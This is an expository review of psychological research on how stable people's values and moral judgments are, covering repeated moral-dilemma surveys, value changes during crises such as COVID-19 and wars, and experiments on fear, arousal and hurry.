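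Daniel and colleagues suggest that these adolescents see loyalty to their ethnic culture as a form of independence from the society around them. For example, a girl who keeps her grandparents' customs in a Bremen classroom both conforms and stands out. This is plausible, but oddly, the adolescents' values in the ethnic role also conflicted with their values at home, where one would expect the ethnic culture to be strongest. On a statistical map of the answers, conformity and self-direction had swapped places in the ethnic role. Mixing up the two sets of survey items would produce the same swap, so the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

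### The same dilemma a week later

Moral judgments about particular cases are less abstract than values, and they may be less stable. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave people six dilemmas in which someone could save five others by causing one person's death. In one, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five. In another, a visitor to a chemical plant could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". They judged the same dilemmas three times, with six to eight days between rounds. The researchers changed the characters' names between the first two rounds to make the stories harder to recognise.

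Of the 288 people who completed the first two rounds, 54% changed sides on at least one dilemma, moving from one half of the scale to the other. On average, people changed sides on 14% of the dilemmas between the first two rounds, and the 241 who returned for the third changed sides on 12% between the second and third. The surgeon dilemma had the fewest changes (8% between the first two rounds) and the gas leak dilemma had the most (20%). The correlation between answers to the same dilemma averaged 0.66 between the first two rounds and 0.74 between the second and third.

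Careless answers near the middle of the scale could explain some of this, since a slip from 3 to 5 counts as changing sides. But people who changed sides between the first two rounds moved 3.6 points on average, more than half the length of the scale.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested several explanations and found little support for any of them:

- **The dilemmas are unusually hard.** Their correlations were similar to those for other moral questionnaires, including ones that ask about general principles.
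- **People become more confident.** Confident people should give more extreme answers the second time. Among changes that stayed on the same side of the scale, only 45% were towards the extreme.
- **People change their minds for a reason.** People usually keep an opinion that they have reached by thinking it over. But those who changed sides on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of changing sides on it again. Tests of reflective and open-minded thinking hardly predicted who would change. Only 16% of people said that thinking or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas, and they accounted for about 19% of the changes of side.

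Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that measurement error could explain the changes. People may not take an imaginary gas leak seriously, and might judge a real one more consistently. Passing influences such as mood or tiredness could also explain the changes, but the study didn't test them. Either way, a single dilemma is a poor guide to a person's moral outlook. If a psychologist used one to sort people by whether they would sacrifice one life to save five, about one person in seven would be in the other group when retested a week later.

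Averaging each person's answers over several dilemmas should raise the correlation between surveys, but the evidence for this is unclear. Helzer and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of 0.66, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who found the same figure, treat their result as a replication. But Helzer and colleagues correlated people's average answers to five dilemmas, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong averaged the correlations for single dilemmas. The older figure should therefore have been higher. It may not have been because Helzer and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no" answers.

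### Close calls over a kidney

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, each person judged a dilemma at most three times, too few to show whether someone has a usual answer and only occasionally departs from it. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in things such as how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and whether anyone depended on them. People made 60 of these choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the choices appeared in every session.

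The researchers analysed data from 19 people in one study and 52 in a larger one. In the larger study, almost everybody agreed on three of the six repeated choices, and individuals gave their own usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. Opinion was divided on the other three, where people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 gave their usual answer every time on all six choices.

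These percentages measure something different from the 14% for the dilemmas, although the numbers are similar. If someone departs from her usual answer one time in seven, two of her answers picked at random will differ about a quarter of the time. Measured by how often two answers differ, the divisive kidney choices may have been less stable than the dilemmas.

On the divisive choices, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, with medians of 8 and 6 seconds, so haste wasn't the cause. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either, because the patients differed in all five respects in the three divisive choices and also in one that everyone agreed about.

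The best explanation for the changed answers was that some choices were close. The researchers used all of each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to years gained, waiting time and so on, then scored both patients using those weights. On the divisive choices, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave steadier answers (a correlation of 0.43). Someone who finds two patients almost equally deserving may pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday without any change in her values.

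Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. The results also help explain why the number of differences between the patients matters so little. People answered most consistently when the patients differed in eight respects, seven of which favoured the same patient. They were less consistent when the patients differed in only four respects, with two favouring each patient.

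Both teams also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a statistical model to each session and checked how often a person's models predicted the same choice. In the larger of the 2024 studies, two models of the same person made the same prediction about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for models of different people. The real gap is probably larger, because the single-session models used to compare a person with themselves were noisier. Each was based on only 60 choices, which is too few to determine a person's rule exactly. Even when the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule without deviating, the models' predictions matched only 89% of the time. The models used to compare different people were less noisy because they drew on all of each person's sessions.

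Keswani and colleagues found that the steadiest people increasingly relied on the features they cared about most, while others took many features into account and kept changing the weight they gave to each. People may have relied on fewer features because they had worked out what they cared about, or because they were tired of comparing patients. Keswani and colleagues point out that people's choices alone can't show which reason they had.

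The two teams studied this because some developers want AI systems to learn people's moral views from choices like these, and usually ask each person only once. Models trained to predict the choices of the least steady people had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than models for the steadiest people. Boerstler and colleagues note that close calls are a particular problem because they also reveal the most about where a person draws the line.

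### Values that fit together badly

*Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a person's values eventually change when they conflict with one another. In the study, 7,126 children and adolescents, in 13 samples from six countries, reported their values between two and six times.

The researchers used a method called unfolding to measure how coherent a single child's values are. A computer places the ten values as points on a flat map, then adds a point for each child, as close as possible to the values the child rates highly and as far as possible from those the child rates low. This is easy for a child who loves novelty and independence and dislikes rules, but hard for one who puts achievement at the top and power at the bottom, because achievement and power are neighbours on the map and no point is close to one and far from the other.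 The misfit coefficient, K, measures how badly the distances on the map match the child's ratings, so a higher K means a less coherent set of values.

Daniel and colleagues calculated K twice, once with a map drawn from the answers of the child's own sample and once with a map fixed in advance to match Schwartz's circle. They measured how much each child's values changed afterwards by the largest change in any one value and by how unevenly the ten values changed.

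Children with a higher K at the start changed more. Pooled across samples, the correlations were between 0.29 and 0.40 for the map based on the child's own sample, and between 0.15 and 0.20 for Schwartz's circle. Of the 88 separate correlations, 80 were positive and statistically significant. They were based on children with complete answers, 4,519 for changes between the first two surveys and 4,034 for trends over three or more. The pooled correlations mean that K accounts for between about 2% and 16% of the differences in how much children changed.

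Daniel and colleagues suggest that incoherence may be uncomfortable, or may make it hard to act on one's values, so children change until their values fit together better. They also accept that incoherence could result from change already under way. For instance, if a boy starts to care more about independence, his values may clash until he cares less about conformity.

But noise could produce the same correlation without any change in values. A child who ticks boxes at random will have a jumbled profile in the first survey and a different one in the next. The correlation was weaker for trends over three or more surveys (0.29) than for differences between the first two (up to 0.40), as one would expect if noise were partly responsible, although the two figures come from different sets of samples. A fairer test would compare K in the first survey with changes between the second and third,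 so that a careless answer in the first survey couldn't affect both measures. Even then, children who answer carelessly every time could still produce a correlation.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the result applies to adults. Daniel and colleagues chose young people because adults' values change so little that there would be little to predict. Children's values also become more coherent as they grow up, so a high K may partly be a sign of immaturity, which adults with clashing values can't outgrow in the same way. The correlation was about the same for six-year-olds and teenagers, though, so it doesn't seem to depend on any one stage of childhood. Most of the samples were also Western, and people in cultures that are more comfortable with contradiction may feel less need to resolve it.

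If the finding holds for adults, a crisis should change the values of people with a high K the most. Researchers could check this among people who filled in a values questionnaire before the crisis began.

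## Surveys taken before, during and after crises

Few people have filled in a values questionnaire shortly before a disaster, because researchers can't predict when one will happen. Most researchers who have compared values before and after a crisis were already running a survey for another reason when it began, and then asked the same questions again.

Some researchers surveyed the same people again, so they could see who had changed and by how much. Others surveyed a new sample, so a difference between the averages might only reflect a different mix of respondents. A few projects began after the crisis had started, when values could already have changed.

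### New samples each time

*Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident* (Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova, 2006) compared matched groups of Finnish students from before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the first study, of 419 adolescents, those who answered the day after the attacks valued security more than those who had answered before, but in two later groups its importance had fallen back towards its earlier level. Stimulation mattered less after the attacks. The second study, of 222 university students, also found that security became more important and then less so. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hannes, Schiffer and von Nitzsch, 2024) reports that Verkasalo and colleagues dated the return to between eleven days and five months after the attacks and called it a "bounce-back effect".

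Nobody had attacked Finland, so the students were in little more danger than the week before. The main change was in the news, which on 12 September kept bringing security to mind. This fits well with Oyserman's account, in which values influence people when something brings them to mind. A rise that appears overnight and fades within months looks more like the effect of such reminders than a change in life goals.

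The financial crisis of 2008 lasted much longer. In *Changes in Young Europeans' Values During the Global Financial Crisis*, Sortheix, Parker and colleagues (2019) studied answers from 54,931 people aged 16 to 35 in 16 countries. The answers came from seven rounds of the European Social Survey, which draws a new representative sample in each country every two years. The researchers counted the rounds from 2002 to 2008 as before the crisis and those from 2010 to 2014 as after it. After the crisis, young people gave more importance to security, tradition and benevolence, and somewhat more to conformity. They gave less importance to hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

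A 16-year-old in the 2014 round had been 4 when the survey began, so this is partly a comparison between generations. Sortheix and colleagues allowed for unemployment, household income and trends unrelated to the crisis, but anything else that happened to young Europeans after 2008 could still have affected the result. They also corrected for each person's average rating, and that correction may account for part of the fall in self-direction, as with the invented ratings of Ruth, Omar and Lena. The effect may also be limited to young people, since they cite an analysis of six rounds of the same survey that found the values of adults in general highly stable.

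### The same people before and during the pandemic

Ella Daniel, Anat Bardi and three colleagues surveyed a panel of Australians in 2017, 2018 and 2019, then again in April 2020 (2,321 respondents) and at the end of that year (1,442 respondents). Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), they report that values were stable before the pandemic. In April 2020, conservation values became more important and openness to change became less important. By late 2020, conservation had not returned to its earlier level. Self-transcendence held steady at first but had fallen by the end of the year. Self-enhancement didn't change.

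Openness to change had recovered overall by late 2020, but people still valued pleasure less than before, and they valued independence and intellectual pursuits more. Part of the original fall had little to do with the virus. According to the University of Western Australia's *Personal values found to backflip during COVID-19* (2021), the importance of stimulation and challenge was already declining before 2020, and the decline sped up when the pandemic began.

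The drop in self-transcendence does not necessarily mean that people cared less about others, although Julie Lee, one of the researchers, spoke of "decreasing care for others" in the university's announcement. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* (Tobita, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Australian study used best–worst scaling, in which people look at small sets of values and pick the most and least important in each. A value's score is the number of times a person picks it as most important minus the number of times they pick it as least important. The scores of all the values therefore add up to zero, and one can rise only if others fall.

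By late 2020, conservation was still higher than before the crisis, openness to change had returned to its earlier level, and self-enhancement had not changed. Self-transcendence more or less had to be lower, because the scores measure each value relative to the others. A woman who now puts her family's safety first may care about strangers as much as she did in 2019 and still get a lower score for it.

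In Poland, by contrast, people rated each value separately, so they could raise all of them. *Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland* (Bojanowska, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2021) followed 215 adults who had answered a values questionnaire in June 2019, nine months before the first lockdown, and who answered again two and four weeks into the lockdown. At two weeks, only hedonism had fallen, while ten of the 19 values in Schwartz's later theory had risen, including both kinds of security, both kinds of conformity, tolerance, and care for close others.

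These changes were small. On the six-point scale, the average rating of personal security went from 4.85 to 4.96. Dividing the rise by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings differed in 2019, gives

(4.96 − 4.85) / 0.75 ≈ 0.15.

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a person in the middle of the group in 2019 who moved up by that much would have passed about 6% of the original group. The German peace activists' conservation values took about six years to rise as far, relative to the length of the scale. So the change was fast by ordinary standards, but it would have been hard for anyone who knew these people to notice.

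Even that may overstate how much security rose in people's priorities. The published averages are uncorrected ratings, and the average rating across all 19 values also rose, from 4.34 to 4.41. If we subtract that general rise, security gained only about 0.04 of a point in the first two weeks, and by the fourth week it was no higher relative to the other values than before the pandemic. Independence of thought rose by 0.18 of a point before the correction and 0.11 after it, more than either kind of security. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a threat immediately moves people toward the conservative side of Schwartz's circle.

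Dropout also weakens the sample. Fewer than one in five of the original 1,161 people stayed, and those who stayed were about ten years older on average than the original group.

Slovenian students' values moved in the opposite direction from the Poles'. Potocan and Nedelko (2023), in *How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19*, compared the values of 85 business students during the first lockdown with their values before and after it. All four of Schwartz's broad groups fell during the lockdown. Because these groups cover all the values, they can't all fall relative to their own average, so the ratings themselves must have dropped. Of these surveys, this one comes closest to showing values weakening across the board. The drop may also reflect low mood, since a student confined by lockdown may find it hard to say that anything is very much like her. Self-transcendence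 was still the most important group during the lockdown.

In France, Bonetto and colleagues didn't use an earlier survey for comparison, but asked people to fill in the questionnaire twice, once for their life in general and once for the lockdown. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* (Vecchione, 2022) reports that people rated conservation as more important for the lockdown than for life in general, and self-enhancement and openness to change as less important. These answers show how people thought the pandemic had affected them. They may have been right, but they may also have been reporting what anyone would expect a pandemic to do.

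### Worry and lost income

Some people's values changed more than others'. The two Australian surveys in 2020 asked people how worried they were about catching the virus. According to SPSP's account, conservation rose especially among people worried about their health. Self-transcendence later fell more among worried people too.

Australia had few infections at the time, so most of these people were responding to a danger they had only heard about. If worry changes values, a frightening crisis that harms few people could shift them more than a deadly one that people take calmly. But the researchers didn't ask about worry before 2020. Some people may have worried more because safety had become more important to them, or an anxious temperament could have caused both. The Polish panel is little help in separating these explanations because almost everyone in it was worried, with an average health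 concern of 8.2 out of 10.

Vecchione surveyed 187 Italians in July 2020, when Covid-19 was receding, and again in November, at the peak of the second wave. On average, their values hardly changed. The largest shift in any of the four groups of values was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the rank-order correlations were between 0.71 and 0.78, which is high even for ordinary times. However, conservation values tended to rise more among the 44 people who said their household finances had worsened since before the pandemic than among the rest.

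That difference was modest (a standardised effect of 0.18), and people judged their earlier finances from memory. Vecchione also had no survey from before the pandemic. The Italians' values may have already changed in March, when Italy became the first country in Europe to lock down, and not changed back.

Unusually, he also asked people about their behaviour. Those whose conservation values had risen reported more behaviour that fit those values, such as taking special steps to avoid illness and obeying traffic rules even when breaking them would cause no danger. Rises in openness to change also went with matching behaviour, but changes in self-transcendence and self-enhancement did not. Since people described their behaviour only in November, he couldn't rule out that the behaviour came first, because someone who has worn a mask for three months may conclude that she must care about safety.

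Hardship can also push values in a different direction. In the European study, the effect of the financial crisis depended on how much a country spent on welfare. Young people came to care more about power and, to a lesser extent, achievement where spending was low, and less about both where it was high. Sortheix and colleagues had expected welfare spending to soften every effect of the crisis, but tradition and benevolence rose more in the high-spending countries. Perhaps people who can count on unemployment benefit have more attention to spare for their friends, while those who can't focus on their own position.

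The Senegalese results fit that explanation. Tobita and colleagues surveyed residents of the city of Saint-Louis in 2018 and again in 2022, after the pandemic and a steep rise in food prices. Average spending per person had fallen by a fifth. Residents gave more importance to power and achievement than in 2018, and less to benevolence, universalism, hedonism and self-direction. Schwartz's exception for people short of material means would predict the greater importance of power.

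The result may also be partly due to the wording. The only question about power was whether it was important to be rich and to have a lot of money and expensive things. Someone who can no longer afford rice may well say yes without wanting to dominate anybody. Inglehart's question about rising prices had the same problem. And because there were four years and at least two crises between the surveys, nobody can tell which crisis caused the change.

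### Who counts as one of us

Security usually becomes more important to people in a crisis, at least for a while, but care for others follows no single pattern. Daniel, Fortuna and colleagues surveyed young Israelis during the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon and again afterwards. According to Tobita and colleagues' summary, tradition, power and security were more important to them during the war than afterwards, while benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism were less important. Comparing the two surveys can't show whether their values ever returned to pre-war levels. But the change in benevolence during the war was clearly the opposite of the rise seen after the financial crisis.

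| Crisis | Reported by | Security | Benevolence | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War with Lebanon, 2006 | Tobita and colleagues, summarising the Israeli study | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Financial crisis, young Europeans | Sortheix and colleagues | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Pandemic in Australia, late 2020 | University of Western Australia and SPSP | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Pandemic in Poland, two weeks into lockdown | Bojanowska and colleagues | Higher | Higher for caring, unchanged for dependability | Higher for thought, unchanged for action |
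| Pandemic and food prices, Senegal | Tobita and colleagues | No rise reported | Lower | Lower |

Sortheix and colleagues had predicted the rise in benevolence in Europe, because people under stress both seek support from family and friends and give it. They expected universalism, which extends care more widely, to fall. They also cite research which found that during recession in the United States, people became more concerned with helping family and close acquaintances but no more concerned about their community or the environment.

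This explanation makes sense for the financial crisis, but it should also apply to a war, and benevolence fell in the Israeli study. The young Israelis may have had less to do for their friends during the fighting. Or benevolence may have fallen because the scores are relative, so when tradition, power and security all rise, something else has to fall.

The pandemic also complicated matters by changing how much people saw of one another. The Australian researchers suggest that distance from other people led to emotional distance. Hannes and colleagues thought that too much company could have a similar effect. They asked 1,328 German students about their priorities in four separate samples between January 2019 and January 2022, two of them before the pandemic. Students sampled during the second lockdown gave less weight to family and partner than earlier samples had. Many were living with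 their parents at the time, and the researchers had predicted the fall because they expected the students' need for family to be more than satisfied already.

These students weighed twelve values while working through a real decision that mattered to them, whereas the other groups filled in a questionnaire about life in general. The students' answers are therefore closer to how they actually behave, but the weights also depend on the decision. A student choosing between two master's programmes has less reason to think about her boyfriend than one choosing between two cities. A lockdown probably changes which decisions students face.

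Concern for nature changed just as unevenly. It rose among the Polish adults and, during the second lockdown, among the German students, when walking in the woods was one of the few things they were still allowed to do. It fell among the Australians. Klösch, Wardana and Hadler (2021) report in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the willingness to sacrifice* that people in Austria became less willing to make sacrifices for the environment. Such sacrifices involve a trade-off, and a family that has just lost an income may care about nature as much as before and still refuse to pay more for cleaner energy.

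In these surveys, people facing a crisis mostly seem to give some values more importance and others less, which doesn't fit very well with the simple claim that values weaken. Which values change depends on the threat and on whether anyone will help people through it. Some of the evidence for this reordering, however, comes from the method. Best–worst scaling and corrected ratings show only how values change relative to one another, so they can't detect a general weakening. Uncorrected ratings can, and they rose in Poland, fell in Slovenia and barely changed in Italy.

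### Freedom and democracy

Civil liberties are the sharpest test of whether values hold in a crisis, because governments ask people to give up some of their freedoms. Values surveys measure support for civil liberties only indirectly. A student who badly wants his own freedom back would score highly on self-direction, whatever he thought of other people's right to protest. Someone who prizes freedom may also accept a month-long curfew because she thinks the reason is good.

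Welzel, Boehnke and colleagues (2024), in *The Values in Crisis Project*, describe how a pandemic might affect support for democracy. Fear could make people want order, authority and conformity, and so make authoritarian government more attractive. A shared threat could instead strengthen solidarity, and living with restrictions could teach people to appreciate their freedoms. Both could also happen at once, with anxious people moving toward authoritarianism and people open to new experience moving toward democracy. Average support for democracy might then stay the same while the country became more divided.

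Some evidence supports the idea that people value freedom more when it is restricted. Most of the changes that Hannes and colleagues found among German students faded as the pandemic became normal, but the greater weight on freedom and independence lasted into 2022. In Australia, self-direction rose sharply towards the end of 2020. Lee nevertheless warned that more conservative values and less care for others were "fertile ground for authoritarian policies". Lee based this prediction on the value scores, which do not measure support for any policy.

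News coverage at first shifted in the opposite direction. In *COVID-19 and Changing Values* (2022), van de Poel, de Wildt and van Kooten Pássaro studied which values news articles discussed. According to Hannes and colleagues, a computer analysis of articles from six countries found that safety and health appeared more often in the first months of the pandemic, while democracy, privacy and social and economic equality appeared less often. The balance later returned towards normal. A change in what newspapers cover does not necessarily mean that their readers' values have changed.

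Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in Ukraine one month before the war, one month after it began, and eight months later, in *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*. They measured identity fusion, a feeling of being one with something, which tends to go with a willingness to fight and die for it. Fusion with the country and with democracy was higher just after the war began, and lower again in the last survey.

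Ukrainians felt more attached to democracy when the danger was greatest, the opposite of what we would expect if threats simply made people favour strong rulers. But their enemy was a foreign state, so defending democracy and defending the country were much the same thing. These aims can conflict when a government suspends elections to fight a virus or restricts its own citizens after a terrorist attack. Each survey also had different participants, and people who stay at home and answer an online questionnaire in the first months of a war may differ from those who have fled or gone to fight.

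To see whether people would trade freedom for safety, researchers have to ask about the two together. Welzel and colleagues only began asking how important freedom is compared with protecting health in the second round of their survey, in early 2021. Their data can therefore show whether that preference shifted over the following year, but not how readily people gave up freedom in the first lockdown compared with the year before.

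### How long the changes last

Most surveys that continued after the first shock found that people's answers moved at least partway back to their earlier levels. The best measured case comes from Spain, where Bautista and colleagues asked Spaniards every November from 2017 to 2022 how strongly they felt one with their country, on a scale from 0 to 6. They surveyed a new sample each year, 22,826 people in all.

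| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fusion with the country | 2.32 | 2.26 | 2.31 | 2.72 | 2.43 | 2.21 |

The jump in 2020 was 0.28 of a standard deviation, nearly twice the rise in personal security in Poland. A year later, when perhaps half the respondents were relieved and half still afraid, the average had already fallen most of the way back. By 2022 the rise had disappeared. Students passed the questionnaire to family and friends, so the figures don't represent Spain as a whole. But the researchers used the same method each year, and in a separate experiment that supported the explanation, people reminded of the pandemic reported more fusion with their country than people who weren't.

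The feeling faded in Spain as the danger passed, but in Ukraine it faded while the war continued. The Polish panel looks similar to Ukraine on a smaller scale. Between the second and fourth weeks of lockdown, reported deaths in Poland rose from 22 to 232 and the government kept tightening the rules. Yet five of the ten values that had risen, including both kinds of security, were no longer clearly above their June 2019 levels. People seem to respond more to a threat's arrival than to its size, and then get used to it.

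Bardi and Goodwin's theory of value change, as described by Hannes and colleagues, would explain most of this by repetition. In this theory, a single reminder of a value, or occasion for thinking about it, changes a person's priorities only briefly. The change lasts if the reminders keep coming and the person begins to think and act differently, although one overwhelming event can sometimes be enough. That would account for both the short-lived effect of the news on Finnish students and the longer effect of the financial crisis, when a young Spaniard or Greek might look for work every morning for years.

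The Australian results are also consistent with this. Conservation values were still raised eight or nine months after the pandemic began, even though the virus had not spread far, and the researchers suggest that social distancing may have kept them up. The Ukrainian results are harder to explain, because fusion with the country fell even though air raid sirens are very persistent reminders. However, fusion with a country is different from the importance of security, and it may depend on an excitement that people cannot keep up for eight months.

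A return to the old average also doesn't show that people returned to their old priorities. After the Slovenian lockdown, self-transcendence and conservation went back to roughly their earlier levels, but openness to change and self-enhancement rose higher than before. Openness to change, which had ranked third of the four groups during the lockdown, now ranked first. For a 20-year-old released from lockdown in June, this may have been the start of a lasting change or only a temporary effect of enjoying the summer.

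For the Values in Crisis panel, Welzel and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people each in Germany and the United Kingdom in the spring of 2020, then went back to them in early 2021 and early 2022. By the last round, 877 of the Germans and 767 of the British remained. The youngest were the most likely to drop out. People aged 16 to 24 made up 13% of the German sample at the start but 4% of those who took part in all three rounds, so anyone who compares the averages without adjusting for age could mistake the loss of young people for a shift toward tradition.

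The project also began too late to catch the first reaction. Its questions come largely from established surveys such as the European Social Survey, so researchers can compare the answers with those other people gave before 2020, but not with the same people's earlier answers. Research on the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 has the same limit. *Psychological function in the context of protracted stress during war* (Greenwald, Katsoty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 16,000 Israelis, with follow-ups after six months and a year. Its earliest answers came eight days after the attack, so it could have missed a rapid change like the one in Finland, where people placed more importance on security within a day even though nobody there was in danger.

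## Experiments on people under pressure

An Australian who filled in a values questionnaire in April 2020 had several reasons to answer differently from the year before. She might have been afraid of the virus, short of money, or too rushed to think, with children at home and rules that kept changing. She had also learned a good deal about epidemics. Surveys from before and during the pandemic can show that security became more important to people like her, but they can't be used to separate the effects of fear, scarcity, hurry and new information, because all four arrived together. If she wants more safety because she has learned that the danger is real, her values may not have changed, but if she wants it because she is frightened, she may want less of it once she calms down.

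Experimenters separate these causes by randomly choosing which participants to expose to one of them. If people who were frightened then behave differently from those who were not, fear is probably the reason, since random assignment should have made the two groups about the same in other ways. Experimenters cannot ethically starve volunteers or flood their street, so they use mild substitutes, such as a clip from a horror film, a hand in ice water or a remark about being late.

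### What hunger and fear do to a choice

Many of these experiments test ideas that the economist George Loewenstein brought together in the 1990s. *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) distinguishes a person's tastes from "visceral factors" such as hunger, thirst, pain, sexual desire, drug cravings, moods and emotions. Tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection, and the changes last. Visceral factors rise and fall with circumstances, feel good or bad in themselves, and can pass without changing the person. Values are more like tastes in this respect, so on Loewenstein's account a starving man who steals bread may still have the same values as before.

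As a visceral factor such as hunger grows stronger, it narrows attention to whatever would relieve it. A very hungry man will give up almost anything for food and prefer a little food now to a lot tomorrow. He also thinks more about himself and less about other people. Loewenstein notes that interrogators use hunger, pain and lack of sleep because these can make even strong-willed prisoners betray their friends.

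The impatience should be limited to things that bring relief. Loewenstein expected hunger to have little effect on a man's choice between money today and money next month, provided he couldn't spend the money on food. Experiments on stress seem to fit this prediction. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled the available studies and found that stress didn't make people more impatient for money.

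Loewenstein also put the theory in mathematical form. He writes the value that a person actually puts on something as v(x, a, t), where x is the amount on offer, a is the strength of the visceral factor and t is the delay before she gets it. The value she thinks she ought to put on it is vᵈ(x, a, t). Suppose a woman believes that two offers of water deserve equal weight: x when she is mildly thirsty (a), and x* when she is very thirsty (a*). Then

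vᵈ(x*, a*, 0) = vᵈ(x, a, 0).

According to his first proposition, when the water is in front of her she will still value the second offer more:

v(x*, a*, 0) > v(x, a, 0).

If both offers lie in the future (t > 0), she will value them about equally, as she thinks she should. She can therefore make a sensible plan for how to act when she is thirsty tomorrow, then abandon it once the thirst arrives. Loewenstein adds that people underestimate how strongly states like thirst will affect them later, and gradually forget how strongly they did in the past. He called these claims propositions to show that they were tentative.

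One of his examples comes from a study of childbirth. Most of the pregnant women said they wanted to avoid anaesthesia, and most of those changed their minds once labour became painful, though none did before labour began. Ignorance of the pain can't be the whole explanation, because women who had given birth before changed their minds too.

It is less clear that the women made a mistake. Loewenstein measures the distortion against what a person considers in her own interest, and in most of his examples, such as a relapse into heroin, the calm judgment is plainly the better one. But a woman in labour may know more about the pain than she did a month earlier, even if she had felt it years before. Loewenstein accepts that taking painkillers for pain makes sense, so his theory needs a way to tell a reasonable response from an excessive one.

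The theory also offers another explanation if the grocer closes her shop sooner in the flood than she said she would in spring. She may have misjudged in spring how thirst and fear would affect her. In that case, her fairness may not have weakened, and she would have closed just as early in any flood of her life.

### Courage five days in advance

Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2012), in *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, tested whether calm people overestimate how brave they will be. They offered 61 students $2 each to stand up in front of their class five days later and tell a funny story. Thirty answered while calm and then watched 82 seconds of *The Shining*, a horror film. The other 31 watched the clip before answering. Five days later, the researchers asked all the students whether they would tell a story right away.

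| | Agreed five days ahead | Agreed when the time came |
|---|---|---|
| Calm when first asked | 10 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Frightened when first asked | 2 of 31 | 0 of 31 |

All six of the calm students who changed their minds backed out. If students were equally likely to change their minds in either direction, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. The frightened students' forecasts were much closer to what they later did, although the film had nothing to do with public speaking. Van Boven and colleagues argue that fear gave them a better sense of how they would feel in front of the class.

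A simpler explanation is that fear makes people say no. A student who turned down every offer after the film would seem to judge herself well in this experiment, since hardly anybody performed. The second experiment casts some doubt on this explanation, because anger tends to make people more willing to take risks, yet it lowered students' willingness to perform just as fear did. In the third, people were more willing to perform right after exercise, which reduces anxiety. However, the researchers never checked whether the students felt any of these emotions, because they thought asking might weaken the effect.

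Four of the students who were calm at first told a story, compared with none of those who had seen the film first, even though they had seen it five days earlier. Van Boven and colleagues suggest that predictions are partly self-fulfilling, so a promise made in a calm moment may have some influence on a person later. However, the groups were small, and telling a funny story is very different from sharing water in a flood.

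Other researchers have repeated a related experiment on a stronger feeling. In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) asked male students, some of them sexually aroused, hypothetical questions about sex, including what they would do to get it and what risks they would take. Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, report that on questions where arousal was expected to raise the answers, aroused men averaged 53 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the others averaged 36. But the aroused men had to switch between three screen panels while masturbating, so they may have just clicked near the middle of the scale.

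To rule this out, Imhoff and Schmidt played erotic or neutral stories through headphones to 84 people in one experiment and 86 in another. Both men and women gave less inhibited answers about sex after the erotic stories. Their answers about other things that people normally hold back from didn't change, though they should have if arousal made people careless. The analysis left out people on whom the stories hadn't had the intended effect. When the researchers included them, the result in one experiment was no longer statistically significant. *Love on the Brain*, a replication with 91 men and women, also found an effect, but a smaller one.

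If Imhoff and Schmidt are right, strong feelings change people's choices about the things those feelings concern, rather than loosening their standards in general. A frightened grocer, for example, might ration water but still give her customers exact change.

### The hurried seminarians

Hurry can change behaviour without any strong emotion. In December 1970, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to give a short talk in a nearby building. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass by an injured man and a despised foreigner stops to help him. The others were to speak about which jobs suit seminary graduates. An assistant told some students they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare.

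On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned. The man worked for the researchers and rated how much each student helped, without knowing which instructions the student had received. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, counted a student as helping even if he walked on and told somebody inside.

The published averages make it possible to work out how many students were in each group.

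| | Students | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| Time to spare | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Told to go straight over | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| Told they were late | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Talk on the Good Samaritan | 19 | 10 (53%) |
| Talk on jobs | 21 | 6 (29%) |

The famous drop from 63% to 10% is therefore a difference between five students out of eight and one out of ten. The groups were uneven because the researchers mistakenly assigned too many students to the middle one. The effect of hurry was statistically significant, but another experiment of the same size could easily find an effect half as large or much larger.

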